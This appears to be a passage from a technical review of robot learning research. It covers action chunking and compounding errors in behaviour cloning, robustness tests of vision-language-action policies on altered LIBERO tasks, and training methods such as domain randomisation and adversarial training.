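*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that if two copies of the system start a small distance apart and receive the same actions, the distance after t steps is at most C·ρᵗ times the original, for some constant C and some ρ below 1. It also assumes that the effect of a wrong action fades in the same way, and that the policy's plan is stable under the dynamics the policy implicitly expects, even if those dynamics are wrong, as they are in the example.

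Under these conditions, and if the policy's actions do not change too abruptly with the state, long enough chunks keep the total error within a fixed multiple of the policy's error on the demonstrations, however long the episode lasts. The required chunk length is proportional to 1/ln(1/ρ), so if ρ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, chunks must be about ten times as long. The guarantee applies only if the policy executes the whole chunk, not if it predicts many actions and uses only the first.

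Zhang and colleagues built on a 2025 result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, which shows that exponential growth in errors is unavoidable in some stable systems for any learning method that produces smooth policies without memory, and in some unstable systems for any method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations. Avoiding it in those unstable systems requires different training data.

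The standard way to do this is DAgger, short for data aggregation, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the learned policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what the correct action would have been in each of those states.
3. Add these answers to the training data.
4. Train the policy again.

The data then include the policy's own mistakes and how to correct them. A simpler method is to disturb the demonstrator's actions during some demonstrations but record the actions the demonstrator intended. This shows the policy how to recover from small errors and requires only one round of data collection. Zhang and colleagues proved that it can prevent errors from growing exponentially even in unstable systems, provided that the dynamics are smooth and the demonstrator's corrections keep the system stable.

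### Do errors fade in practice?

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether the dynamics were stable in 12 simulated tasks. At each of many thousands of states, Goyal altered one action by about as much as a trained policy's typical error, then replayed the remaining actions unchanged. A state counted as stable if the gap between the altered and original runs clearly shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over 24 steps, and as unstable if the gap clearly grew at a rate that would at least double it over the same period. All other states counted as unresolved.

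Depending on the task and the source of the states, between 0 and 5.5 per cent of states were stable and between 3 and 31 per cent were unstable. The rest were unresolved, mostly because the gap changed too slowly, so typical errors tended to persist rather than shrink. When Goyal measured over 8 steps instead of 24, the unstable share rose to between 40 and 85 per cent, because the gap grew mostly right after the altered action and then levelled off. A short chunk can therefore end while an error is still growing.

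Goyal then let trained policies choose a new action at every step after the disturbance. Only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable, while hundreds were not. In states where errors grew during replay, frequent observation often stopped the growth but almost never reduced the errors. The policies had learned from demonstrations without deliberate disturbances, so they had seen few examples of recovery.

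These measurements make it unlikely that the theorem alone explains why chunks work in these tasks. But they do not show that the robots failed, because two runs can stay a centimetre apart and both pick up the cup.

### Demonstrators who use memory

A person demonstrating a task may choose an action partly from memory, for example by pausing for a second before inserting a part. Researchers call such a demonstrator non-Markovian because the current state is not enough to predict the next action. Most cloned policies receive only the latest one or two camera images, which don't show how long a pause has lasted.

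Suppose every demonstration contains a pause of ten steps. A policy that receives only the current image can at best learn to end the pause with a probability of one in ten at each step. Its pauses would last ten steps on average, but about 4 per cent would last more than 30. Zeng and colleagues found that real policies do worse than this kind of calculation predicts, because a policy that repeats a movement once tends to keep repeating it. A long enough chunk of actions that begins just before the pause contains the whole pause, so the policy does not have to select at each step whether to end it.

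Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation with a simulated robot that attaches a leg to a table. They trained policies on 200 demonstrations from each of three demonstrators:

- A person controlled the robot.
- A program chose each action from the current and previous states, which the policy could also see.
- The same program had added habits that depended on hidden information, such as waiting for up to 16 steps or repeating an alignment movement a preset number of times.

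Every policy took two images as input and predicted 15 actions. The researchers varied the horizon, the number of actions executed before the next observation. Policies trained on the person's demonstrations did best at an intermediate horizon. Policies trained on demonstrations from the program without hidden habits did best with a new observation before every action. When the researchers added the hidden habits to the program, an intermediate horizon was best again.

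Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between human and memoryless demonstrators. Those comparisons are weaker evidence because a person differs from a program in many ways besides memory, whereas the two programs in the table task differed only in the added habits.

The researchers also tried to reduce compounding errors directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even policies trained on the memoryless program did best when they executed four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding errors mattered. Increasing the demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the best horizon only slightly.

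Three rounds of a version of DAgger, each with 40 corrections, also had little effect on the best horizon. The corrections fixed ordinary mistakes such as missed insertions, but policies trained on the program with hidden habits still got stuck repeating movements. The corrections came from the same program, so they contained the same habits.

The two groups disagree about one result. Zhang and colleagues found that longer execution helped in a simulated tool-hanging task even though the policy saw the full state and the demonstrator used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the 100 demonstrations were too few. They also point out that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and that keeping only its successful demonstrations can make its actions appear to depend on the past.

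### Giving the policy a longer history

If missing memory is the cause, a policy given more past observations should need shorter chunks. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the table task with 200 human demonstrations. Policies given 2 images did best when they executed 6 actions at a time, while those given 16 or 20 images did best when they executed 1 or 2 actions at a time.

With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden habits, the best policy with a long history succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time and executed fewer than four actions between observations. The best policy with two images succeeded 90.6 per cent of the time and executed six. The difference in success rate could be due to chance, since each policy was tested on only 500 episodes. There is stronger evidence that policies with a long history work best with fewer actions between observations, because this pattern appeared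 in all four simulated tasks.

They also tested two tasks on a physical two-armed robot. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. In the other, it had to slide a slip of paper into a bag barely wider than the paper. The table shows success rates over 20 trials, with the robot taking ten actions per second.

| Task | Images seen | 2 actions per observation | 4 actions | 8 actions |
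|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

The robot did best when it executed eight actions at a time with two images, or two actions at a time with eight images. Differences between individual results are uncertain because there were so few trials. For example, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 70 to 97 per cent for the best pill result and 53 to 89 per cent for the best result with two images. Twelve images generally worked less well than eight, perhaps because a longer history requires more training data.

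Park and Levine found the opposite effect of history in their simulated tasks. Policies given the previous 24 states along with the current one predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately but performed worse when run. One possible reason is causal confusion. A demonstrator's next action usually resembles the last one, so a policy that is given the history can score well in training by continuing the recent behaviour, but when run it can then continue its own mistakes. Another possible reason is that a longer history is more likely to contain something unfamiliar to the policy.

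The experiments differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Park and Levine's history covered half a second, whereas 16 images in the table task covered about 1.6 seconds and could include a whole pause. Zeng and colleagues' policies also predicted 15 future actions even when they executed only one. In several tasks, Zeng's group used a network that processed recent and older images separately. They also tested several saved versions of each policy to find the best. Neither group has shown which of these differences matters.

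### Evidence from delayed policies

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of using fewer observations from the effect of using older ones. Their delayed policy chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. Park and Levine report that such a policy can match one that executes actions in chunks when both learn from human demonstrations. In Park and Levine's own simulation, a policy with a random delay of 0 to 9 steps performed well, though not as well as one that executed chunks.

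Park and Levine take this as evidence that compounding errors are not the whole explanation, because a delayed policy has as many chances to make an error as one without a delay. The old observation may also help it follow a demonstrator's longer movements. But a delay weakens the policy's reaction to its own recent mistakes. In the earlier example, if the rule u = 0.7x used the value of x from four steps before, the error would eventually grow by about 6 per cent per step instead of 20 per cent. The success of delayed policies therefore fits both explanations.

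Another of Park and Levine's experiments suggests that both causes matter. They changed the demonstrator so that it made a new random plan at every step, which removed its dependence on the past. The gap between policies with and without chunks shrank but did not disappear.

### Revising a plan during a task

In most of these experiments, observing more often also means choosing new actions more often. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having GPT-5.5, a general-purpose AI model, write a short program to control a simulated robot arm. The program receives new measurements at every step and can react to them, but its logic stays fixed until the model rewrites it.

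In one version, the model examined new camera images and rewrote the program every 50 steps of a 500-step episode. In the other, it wrote the program once at the start. Each version attempted 57 tasks once:

| Tasks | Rewritten every 50 steps | Written once |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Kitchen tasks | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Living-room tasks | 4 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| All | 20 of 57 (35.1%) | 2 of 57 (3.5%) |

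The overall difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, although the smaller groups would not be conclusive alone. Both versions used feedback, so the experiment measures the value of revising the plan. Even with perfect measurements, a program that closes the gripper in the wrong place may have no instruction to try again. In a larger set of episodes that included these, later rewrites recovered 27.3 per cent of failed grasps.

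Recovery may not account for the whole gain, because writing a program for only the next 50 steps is easier than writing one program for the entire task. Naouali and colleagues gave the programs the objects' exact positions, so they did not test the effect of errors in locating objects. The median rewrite took 18.8 seconds, so a physical robot that waited for ten rewrites would stand still for about three minutes.

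### When is it safe to act without new observations?

Acting without new observations does little harm when the mechanism corrects small errors and nothing else is likely to change. Opening a drawer from a known position is close to such a case. Acting this way can also help when a policy responds badly to new observations because it lacks memory or has had too little training in recovering from mistakes. In that case, the advantage may disappear if the policy is trained better or given a longer history.

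Acting without new observations is dangerous when something important can happen in the meantime. In Zeng and colleagues' table task, most failures at long horizons occurred because the robot missed the socket or the tabletop slid away as the robot turned the leg. With short horizons, the robot could aim again. In the pill task, eight actions last 0.8 seconds, long enough for a second pill to fall out.

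All of these tasks were fairly static, with nobody moving the objects or bumping the arm, so the results probably understate the risk around people.

In principle, a robot could shorten its execution horizon just in the states where errors are likely to grow. In most of the tasks where Goyal had enough data to test this, a network could partly identify such states from camera images and the robot's joint readings. But shortening the horizon in those states rarely made the policies' errors shrink, so the policies would also need training in how to recover.

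## Tests of robot policies in altered and interrupted tasks

When a test always uses the same layout, a policy can often succeed by repeating movements from training, so a high score doesn't show whether it locates the objects. Since 2025, several research groups have investigated this by altering a set of simulated tasks on which leading vision-language-action models (VLAs) had near-perfect scores.

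### LIBERO and the memorisation claim

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. Researchers usually test policies on 40 of its tasks, in four groups called LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Long. The training data contain 50 human demonstrations of each task. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the tests repeat the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and surroundings. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice.

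Leading VLAs succeed in more than 90 per cent of these tests. Zhou and colleagues altered the tasks for three of these models, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still tried to grasp it in its usual place. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements as before. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the objects had changed places or the task differed slightly. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the high scores mostly reflect memorised action sequences.

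*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs with seven kinds of change and found similar weaknesses. The most damaging changes were a new camera angle and a new starting pose for the arm, which could reduce success from 95 per cent to below 30. π0's success rate fell from 94 per cent to 16 with new camera angles and to 7 with new starting poses. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA with a second camera on the robot's wrist, succeeded 60 per cent of the time with new camera angles, compared with 17 per cent for a version without the wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT also did about as well on LIBERO-Object without an instruction as with one.

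However, when Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black ones, success fell to nearly zero. This rules out strict replay, because a fixed sequence of actions would work just as well with the cameras off. It does not prove that the policies locate objects, since black images could disrupt a policy simply by being unfamiliar.

These results fit a weaker version of the memorisation claim better. A policy may use its cameras to follow a familiar movement and correct small errors, but fail when an object is far from its usual place, much like the game-playing policies that memorised mazes.

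### Problems with the LIBERO-PRO scores

*RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) presents a policy designed to cope with rearranged scenes and examines how LIBERO-PRO calculates its scores. The table gives success rates for each kind of change, averaged over the four groups of tasks. The figures for the first three policies come from LIBERO-PRO's public leaderboard.

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
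|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of objects | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% | 86% |
| Positions of objects | 0% | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 1% | 52% |

The first two changes do not alter the layout or the task, so a policy that repeats its training movements can still do well. OpenVLA therefore scored 52 per cent overall even though it never succeeded after a change of position or task. Only the last two rows are a good test of the memorisation claim.

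The last row has a different problem, which is that the robot can be given the instruction for the old task and then scored on the new one. For each altered task, LIBERO-PRO rewrites the goal and the instruction inside a file but keeps the file's old name, and the standard software takes the instruction from the name. A robot that followed the old instruction correctly would usually fail the test.

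Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instruction each policy on the leaderboard had received. On the leaderboard, π0.5 succeeds in 1 per cent of the altered tasks. In an independent rerun they cite, it succeeded in 4 per cent with the old instruction and 26 per cent with the new one. The rerun comes from an online discussion among the benchmark's users, and Singh and Kanjilal did not repeat it. If it is right, π0.5 responds to instructions more than its leaderboard score suggests, although it still fails about three-quarters of the altered tasks even with the new instruction.

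### Evidence that a policy acts on what it perceives

RageVLA uses a separate network to detect the objects on the table and gives the policy their positions, along with information from the two cameras. A program created the training data by randomly moving and rotating the objects in LIBERO's scenes and adjusting the demonstrators' movements to match. It kept only movements that still completed the task in simulation, which left more than 130,000 examples. Because the objects were almost never in their original places, a policy could not succeed by memorising one path.

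To find out whether the policy used the list, Singh and Kanjilal assigned each object on it another object's position. They left the camera images unchanged and tested the policy in LIBERO's original layouts, where a memorised movement should work best. Success fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, so the policy must have based its movements largely on the positions it received. When the objects themselves had also changed places, the same false list reduced success from 96.5 to 3 per cent.

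Without the list, the policy still succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time in the original layouts and 69 per cent of the time after objects had changed places. Singh and Kanjilal attribute this to the remaining camera information.

They also moved the target object by up to 35 cm along each axis of the table and ran π0.5 on the same tasks. Each result comes from 200 episodes.

| Distance moved | RageVLA, x axis | RageVLA, y axis | π0.5, x axis | π0.5, y axis |
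|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 98% | 99.5% | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 88% | 94% | 59.5% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 90.5% | 83.5% | 39.5% | 18.5% |
| 28 cm | 86.5% | 49.5% | 10.5% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 44.5% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the episodes at 35 cm were impossible for any policy, mostly because the object was out of reach or the basket was no longer on the table. A tenth of the episodes at 28 cm along the y axis were also impossible.

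π0.5's results are also evidence against strict replay. Its LIBERO training used the original demonstrations, in which objects hardly move, yet it usually succeeded when the target was 7 cm from its normal place. A gripper that closed 7 cm away from an object would usually miss it. But π0.5's success then declined steadily with distance, as the weaker version of the claim predicts.

The comparison does not show whether RageVLA's advantage comes from its list of objects or from its training data. Moved objects were a familiar kind of variation for RageVLA but required π0.5 to extrapolate. Appearance was the only factor that Singh and Kanjilal did not vary in training, and RageVLA did worse than the other three policies when objects looked different.

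### Changes before and during a task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), from a team that includes several of LIBERO-PRO's researchers, describes the same failures more cautiously, noting that the behaviour alone does not establish memorisation as the cause. The team tested 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, two from each group. Keeping the goal the same, they made 22 kinds of change before a task began, such as moving an object or a camera, and 20 kinds during it, such as placing an obstacle in the robot's path.

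Changes made during a task reduced success by an average of 26.5 percentage points, and changes made beforehand reduced it by about 32 points. The two sets contain different changes, so this does not mean that interruptions are easier to handle. LingBot-VA, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change, succeeded 57 per cent of the time when the destination moved before the task and 29 per cent when it moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6 per cent of the time when they were made beforehand and 61 per cent when they were made during the task.

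The averages also combine nearly harmless changes with ones that usually cause failure. The next table shows six of the mid-task changes. In the "frozen" column, π0.5 kept receiving the last image from before the change for about an eighth of the task. In the "replay" column, the robot replayed actions from an undisturbed run after the change.

| Change during the task | π0.5, live images | π0.5, frozen images | π0.5, replay | LingBot-VA |
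|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object moves | 50% | 41% | 0% | 53% |
| Obstacle appears in the path | 21% | 41% | 17% | 93% |
| Robot loses the object it is carrying | 65% | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| Camera moves | 16% | 39% | 99% | 61% |
| Lighting changes | 92% | 86% | 99% | 97% |
| Instruction is reworded | 94% | 85% | 99% | 97% |

LingBot-VA had the highest average success under these changes, at 82 per cent, but almost never recovered a lost object. π0.5 averaged 74 per cent but recovered lost objects about two-thirds of the time. The better choice depends on which problems a robot is likely to face.

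### Live and frozen images

The comparison of live and frozen images was meant to test whether policies use new information after a change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* measures this by subtracting the benefit of live images in an undisturbed run from their benefit after a change:

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

S is the success rate, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for runs with and without a change. G is negative for most combinations of policy and change, but it can be negative even when live images help in both kinds of run. If a policy still fails nearly every time after a change, live images can have added little to its success rate there. In undisturbed runs, live images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success from 45.6 to 97.1 per cent, a gain of 51.5 points. After the target moved, they raised it from 0 to 5.4 per cent, so G is 5.4 − 51.5 = −46.1.

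After π0.5 lost an object, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time with live images and 19 per cent without them. But when an obstacle appeared or the camera moved, it did better with old images. The advantage of old images after an obstacle appeared was even larger for Cosmos Policy, which is built on a video-prediction model. It succeeded 9 per cent of the time with live images and 50 per cent with frozen ones.

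The unfamiliar image may have disrupted these policies more than the obstacle itself did. If so, they failed because they reacted badly to new information, not because they ignored it. Strict replay of a fixed action sequence cannot explain this result, since the actions would be the same with live and frozen images.

Observing more often should help if outdated information is the main problem, so the researchers tested this with five policies and five of the changes that require a new plan. Average success was 21.6 per cent when the policies observed again only after executing all their predicted actions, 24.1 per cent when they did so after half, and 19.2 per cent after an eighth. An intermediate execution horizon was best, as in the experiments on undisturbed tasks, but here the differences were small. Two of the policies did better with short horizons and one with long ones.

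### Pausing, replaying and resetting

The replay results came from a test of three ways to respond to a change. For π0.5, replay succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time after nine of the 20 changes. These nine affected only the images, their timing, the instruction or irrelevant objects, so the original movement still worked. Replay failed completely when the target had moved.

Over all 20 changes, replay averaged about 50 per cent, higher than the 36 and 35 per cent that the original OpenVLA and π0 averaged when they continued normally. As with LIBERO-PRO, a policy's average can therefore be misleading without a replay score for comparison.

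Moving the arm back to its position before the change made little difference for four of the five policies. Pausing raised the success rates of the same four by 19 to 28 points. Whatever the change was, the paused robots did about as well as robots in undisturbed runs. When there was an obstacle in its path, for example, Cosmos Policy succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a pause and 9 per cent without a pause. This suggests that pausing let the robot avoid the disturbance, perhaps because the disturbance was over before the robot moved again, so the result may be weak evidence about recovery.

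The fifth policy, OpenVLA-OFT, scored about 49 per cent after a pause. It scored about the same in runs where its images froze but nothing was disturbed, so the interruption alone seems to have been enough to make it fail.

### Training on altered tasks

The researchers then trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations with changes and 800 ordinary ones. There were five kinds of change, each made both before and during tasks. Average success under these changes rose from 47.9 to 70.1 per cent on the eight test tasks, none of which had appeared in the demonstrations with changes.

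Most of this gain came from obstacles, where success rose from 20 to 96 per cent. Success under the other four kinds of change rose by an average of about 9 percentage points. Moved cameras remained difficult, with success rising only from 8 to 21 per cent.

π0.5 can therefore learn to avoid an obstacle in one task and do so in another, which is further evidence that it is not limited to stored movements. However, the ordinary demonstrations included the test tasks, and the test used the same kinds of change as the training. This is generalisation to new combinations of familiar tasks and familiar changes. A kind of change that the policy had never met would be a harder test.

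### Combined changes

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports that policies can handle certain changes separately but not together. One change alters the shape of an opening and the position of the object that goes into it. π0.5 succeeded 70 per cent of the time with this change and 92.5 per cent of the time when an object had a different colour. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65 per cent of the time with both, but it succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time.

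The other policies had almost the same result. Five very different policies were tested on three combinations of changes that included the altered opening, and all 15 scores were between 9.2 and 12.9 per cent. A policy that always solved one of the eight test tasks and never solved the others would score 12.5 per cent. Scores like these would be expected if the combined changes had made seven of the tasks impossible.

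The researchers reviewed about 20,000 recorded runs to check that altered tasks remained solvable. They checked 335 test cases, which matches the number of single changes across the eight tasks, minus one that did not apply. They therefore do not seem to have checked the combinations of changes.

Other results suggest that the combined tests used different settings from the single ones. π0.5 succeeded 20 per cent of the time when an object blocked the destination, but 74 per cent when the researchers also moved one of the robot's joints. A second disturbance is unlikely to make a task so much easier, and the other four policies showed the same effect. Results for each task, or a person's attempt to complete the combined tasks by remote control, could show whether the tasks were still possible. Without these checks, the scores near 12.5 per cent are weak evidence that robustness to single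 changes does not carry over to combinations.

### Changes of different strengths

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs on all 40 tasks with 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. The policies succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of unaltered tasks and 40 to 63 per cent of altered ones. Blocking part of the camera image did the most damage on average, cutting the success rate to about a third of normal.

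Delay affected every policy. π0.5 succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time when its actions took effect one step late, 63.5 per cent at three steps and 35 per cent at five. The policies differed widely under some other changes. Strong motion blur reduced π0.5's success rate to 0.5 per cent, while TBD-VLA, which generates its actions differently, still succeeded 64.5 per cent of the time.

Chen's team also added irrelevant clauses to the instructions. One extra clause reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5 per cent, while most of the other policies lost much less. This failure shows that OpenVLA-OFT does not ignore language, although its good results without any instruction had suggested that it did.

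The overall drop in these tests may be overstated. π0.5's score fell from 97 to 74.5 per cent when the researchers compressed its images so lightly that a person would hardly notice. Many of its other scores at the mildest strength were also close to 75 per cent.

The time limit is a possible reason. Chen and colleagues report stopping every run after 220 steps, whereas *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) lists the usual limit for LIBERO-Long as 520. A quarter of the tasks are from LIBERO-Long, so a policy that ran out of time on all of them and completed the rest would score 75 per cent. The limit cannot be the whole explanation, because it was reportedly the same for unaltered tasks and π0.5 scored 93 per cent with five extra objects on the table. The differences between kinds of change are therefore more reliable than the size of the overall drop.

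### What simulated tabletop tests leave out

These tests simplify physical contact. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary the mass or friction of objects. When the robot loses an object, the simulator places it somewhere within reach, so the object cannot roll away or break. The simulator also represents a push to the arm as a sudden change in the position of a joint, without applying any force. Chen and colleagues varied mass and friction by up to a factor of two in either direction. Stronger variation did not consistently reduce success further, but most of the tasks involve moving light objects and may depend little on either property.

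The scores also record only whether the robot completed the task in time. A robot that knocks over a glass on the way to the basket can still count as successful. None of the 40 tasks involves a person who might reach across the table, so a high score is weak evidence that a robot is safe around people.

Success in simulation may also depend on information that a real robot would not have. RageVLA's object detector learned from exact positions supplied by the simulator, and it recognises only LIBERO's objects. Singh and Kanjilal note that a real robot would need another source for these positions and for the exact position of its cameras. They tested their policy only in simulation, and Chen and colleagues also leave real robots to future work.

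An average over many changes also does not estimate how often a robot will fail in use. Chen and colleagues weight their 22 changes equally, but a warehouse robot might face delays every hour and never receive a misspelled instruction.

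## Comparisons of training methods

Many of the robot policies that failed after an object moved had learned from demonstrations in which objects hardly moved. The obvious remedy is more varied training, which designers can provide by varying conditions at random, searching for conditions in which the policy does badly, or training the policy to work out the conditions for itself. The most useful experiments change only one part of a training method.

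### Domain randomisation

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. At the start of each simulated episode, the simulator drew new values for the puck's mass and friction, the damping of the arm's joints, the height of the table and other properties. Training maximised the average return over all these simulators:

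J(π) = E over μ of [ E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ] ]

Here μ stands for the 95 randomly drawn properties, and the inner average covers the randomness within an episode. Most properties stayed fixed for an episode, but the sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. The designer chooses the probabilities here, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' Bayesian approach uses a similar average but derives them from experience. The policy was trained only in simulation but performed about as well on a real arm as in simulation, even when the simulator's settings were far from the real values.

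The tilting pole illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of randomisation. The tilt follows x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), the policy applies u = −kx, and each step has cost x² + 1.85u². Suppose the simulator now draws a new value of a at the start of each episode, and training finds the k with the lowest average cost over long episodes.

| Values of a in training | Best k | Extra cost when a = 1.1 | Stable up to |
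|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 only | 0.60 | None | a = 1.60 |
| 0.9 or 1.3, equally often | 0.69 | 2% | a = 1.69 |
| 0.5 or 1.7, equally often | 0.98 | 27% | a = 1.98 |

The policy trained on the widest range corrects an ordinary pole harder than necessary, which raises its cost, but it can balance a pole with a = 1.7, which the other two policies cannot. It also stays stable slightly beyond its training range, although its cost at a = 1.9 is more than six times its cost at a = 1.1.

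A policy without memory cannot handle an unlimited range of a. The tilt shrinks only if a − k is between −1 and 1, so no single k works for two poles whose values of a differ by 2 or more. A policy with memory can handle both, because it can estimate a from how the tilt changed after its last action. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) also emphasises memory. It models the simulator as a set of MDPs with adjustable physical properties, and proves that under mild conditions a policy can transfer to the real system without real training data.

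Redrawing *a* at every step would train the policy for a different problem from keeping *a* fixed throughout each episode. If *a* switches at random between 0.5 and 1.7, the rule u = −0.6x keeps the tilt small, because half the steps cut the tilt to a tenth and the other half increase it by only 10 per cent. If *a* stays at 1.7 for the whole episode, the same rule lets the pole fall. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that training with noise redrawn at each step gives robustness mainly in an average sense.

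*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by their excess cost, the extra cost of not knowing the system exactly. With plenty of data and a well-chosen distribution, the excess cost under randomisation falls at the best possible rate. Certainty equivalence, which treats a single estimate of the system as exact, achieves the same rate. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise a system that is known only roughly, though it may be too cautious.

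*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm for finding the best controller under domain randomisation. The algorithm keeps the system stable throughout training and lowers the average cost over the sampled systems in every round. The paper leaves nonlinear systems, which include most robots, to future work.

### How wide should the ranges be?

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) varied only the amount of randomisation. They trained policies to race a small drone through seven gates, randomly varying each of its physical properties by at most 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to include a second, larger drone. The table shows average rewards over 1,000 simulated runs and the results of three 12-second flights by the real drone.

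| Randomisation | Reward in simulation | Reward in flight | Gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 7–10 | 5–7 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 59–60 | 38–39 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 55–56 | 35–36 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 53–54 | 37 |
| General policy | 64.7 | 49–50 | 31 |

The drone policy with the highest reward in simulation performed worst in flight. A little randomisation fixed this and barely reduced the simulated reward. More randomisation made the drone slower without improving its performance further.

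*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) found a similar optimum for humanoid walking. The error in the robot's forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with moderate ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.35 with narrow ones. Sideways speed and turning barely changed. Wider ranges generally made the robot more robust to conditions outside the training range, but very wide ones made it walk too cautiously in normal conditions.

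OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of ranges. Its algorithm starts with a single value for each property and repeats these steps:

1. In some episodes, set one property to the edge of its current range and record how well the policy does.
2. After enough such episodes, widen the range at that edge if the average score is above an upper threshold, or narrow it if the score is below a lower threshold.
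3. Continue training on the new ranges.

"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" (OpenAI, 2019) describes policies trained in simulation with automatic domain randomisation. This method varies simulator settings such as friction and cube size, and widens their ranges only when the policy performs well enough within the current ones. Policies trained this way did better on the real hand than one trained with manually chosen ranges, although the best of them also trained for much longer. The hand solved 60 per cent of cubes that needed 15 turns and 20 per cent of the hardest cubes, which needed 26. A conventional program chose the turns, and the policy only carried them out.

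### Adversarial training

Random draws rarely produce the worst combination of conditions. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the simulated robot at chosen points on its body, such as a foot. The robot's policy π tries to maximise the return and the adversary ν tries to minimise it:

max over π of ( min over ν of E[ r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … ] )

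The algorithm alternates between training the robot's policy for several rounds against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against a fixed policy. In simulated walking, swimming and balancing tasks, the resulting policies coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained without an adversary. They also earned more reward when there were no disturbances.

The adversary can become too strong too early. Suppose the pole's policy uses u = −0.6x, which halves the tilt at each step, and the adversary learns to push in proportion to the tilt, with w = 0.6x. The tilt then grows by 10 per cent per step. If the adversary trains long enough to find a much stronger push, every run ends in a fall, and the runs provide little information about how to improve the policy.

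*On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) shows that in linear-quadratic systems, simply alternating between training the policy and training the adversary can easily make the system unstable if the initial policy cannot already withstand the adversary. The paper also proposes a version that provably converges to the best policy, but it must start from a policy that can already withstand the adversary. Designers therefore usually limit the adversary's strength, and this limit determines which disturbances the policy learns to resist.

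A controller that is robust to the disturbances used in training may not be robust to other kinds. *Robust Gymnasium*, a 2025 test suite, evaluated standard and robust algorithms on more than 60 tasks with disturbances to observations, actions, rewards and the environment. It found significant weaknesses in both types of algorithm.

### Choosing levels by regret

An adversary that designs whole environments can also make the task impossible. For example, if it places walls in a maze, it can minimise the return by sealing off the goal, and the policy learns nothing.

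Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoided this with a method called PAIRED. It trains three networks: a generator that builds levels, the policy that the designer wants, and a second policy that acts as a rival. The generator earns the difference between the rival's return and the policy's return, which estimates the policy's regret. Suppose it can choose between three mazes:

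| Maze | Rival's return | Policy's return | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long winding corridor | 8 | 2 | 6 |

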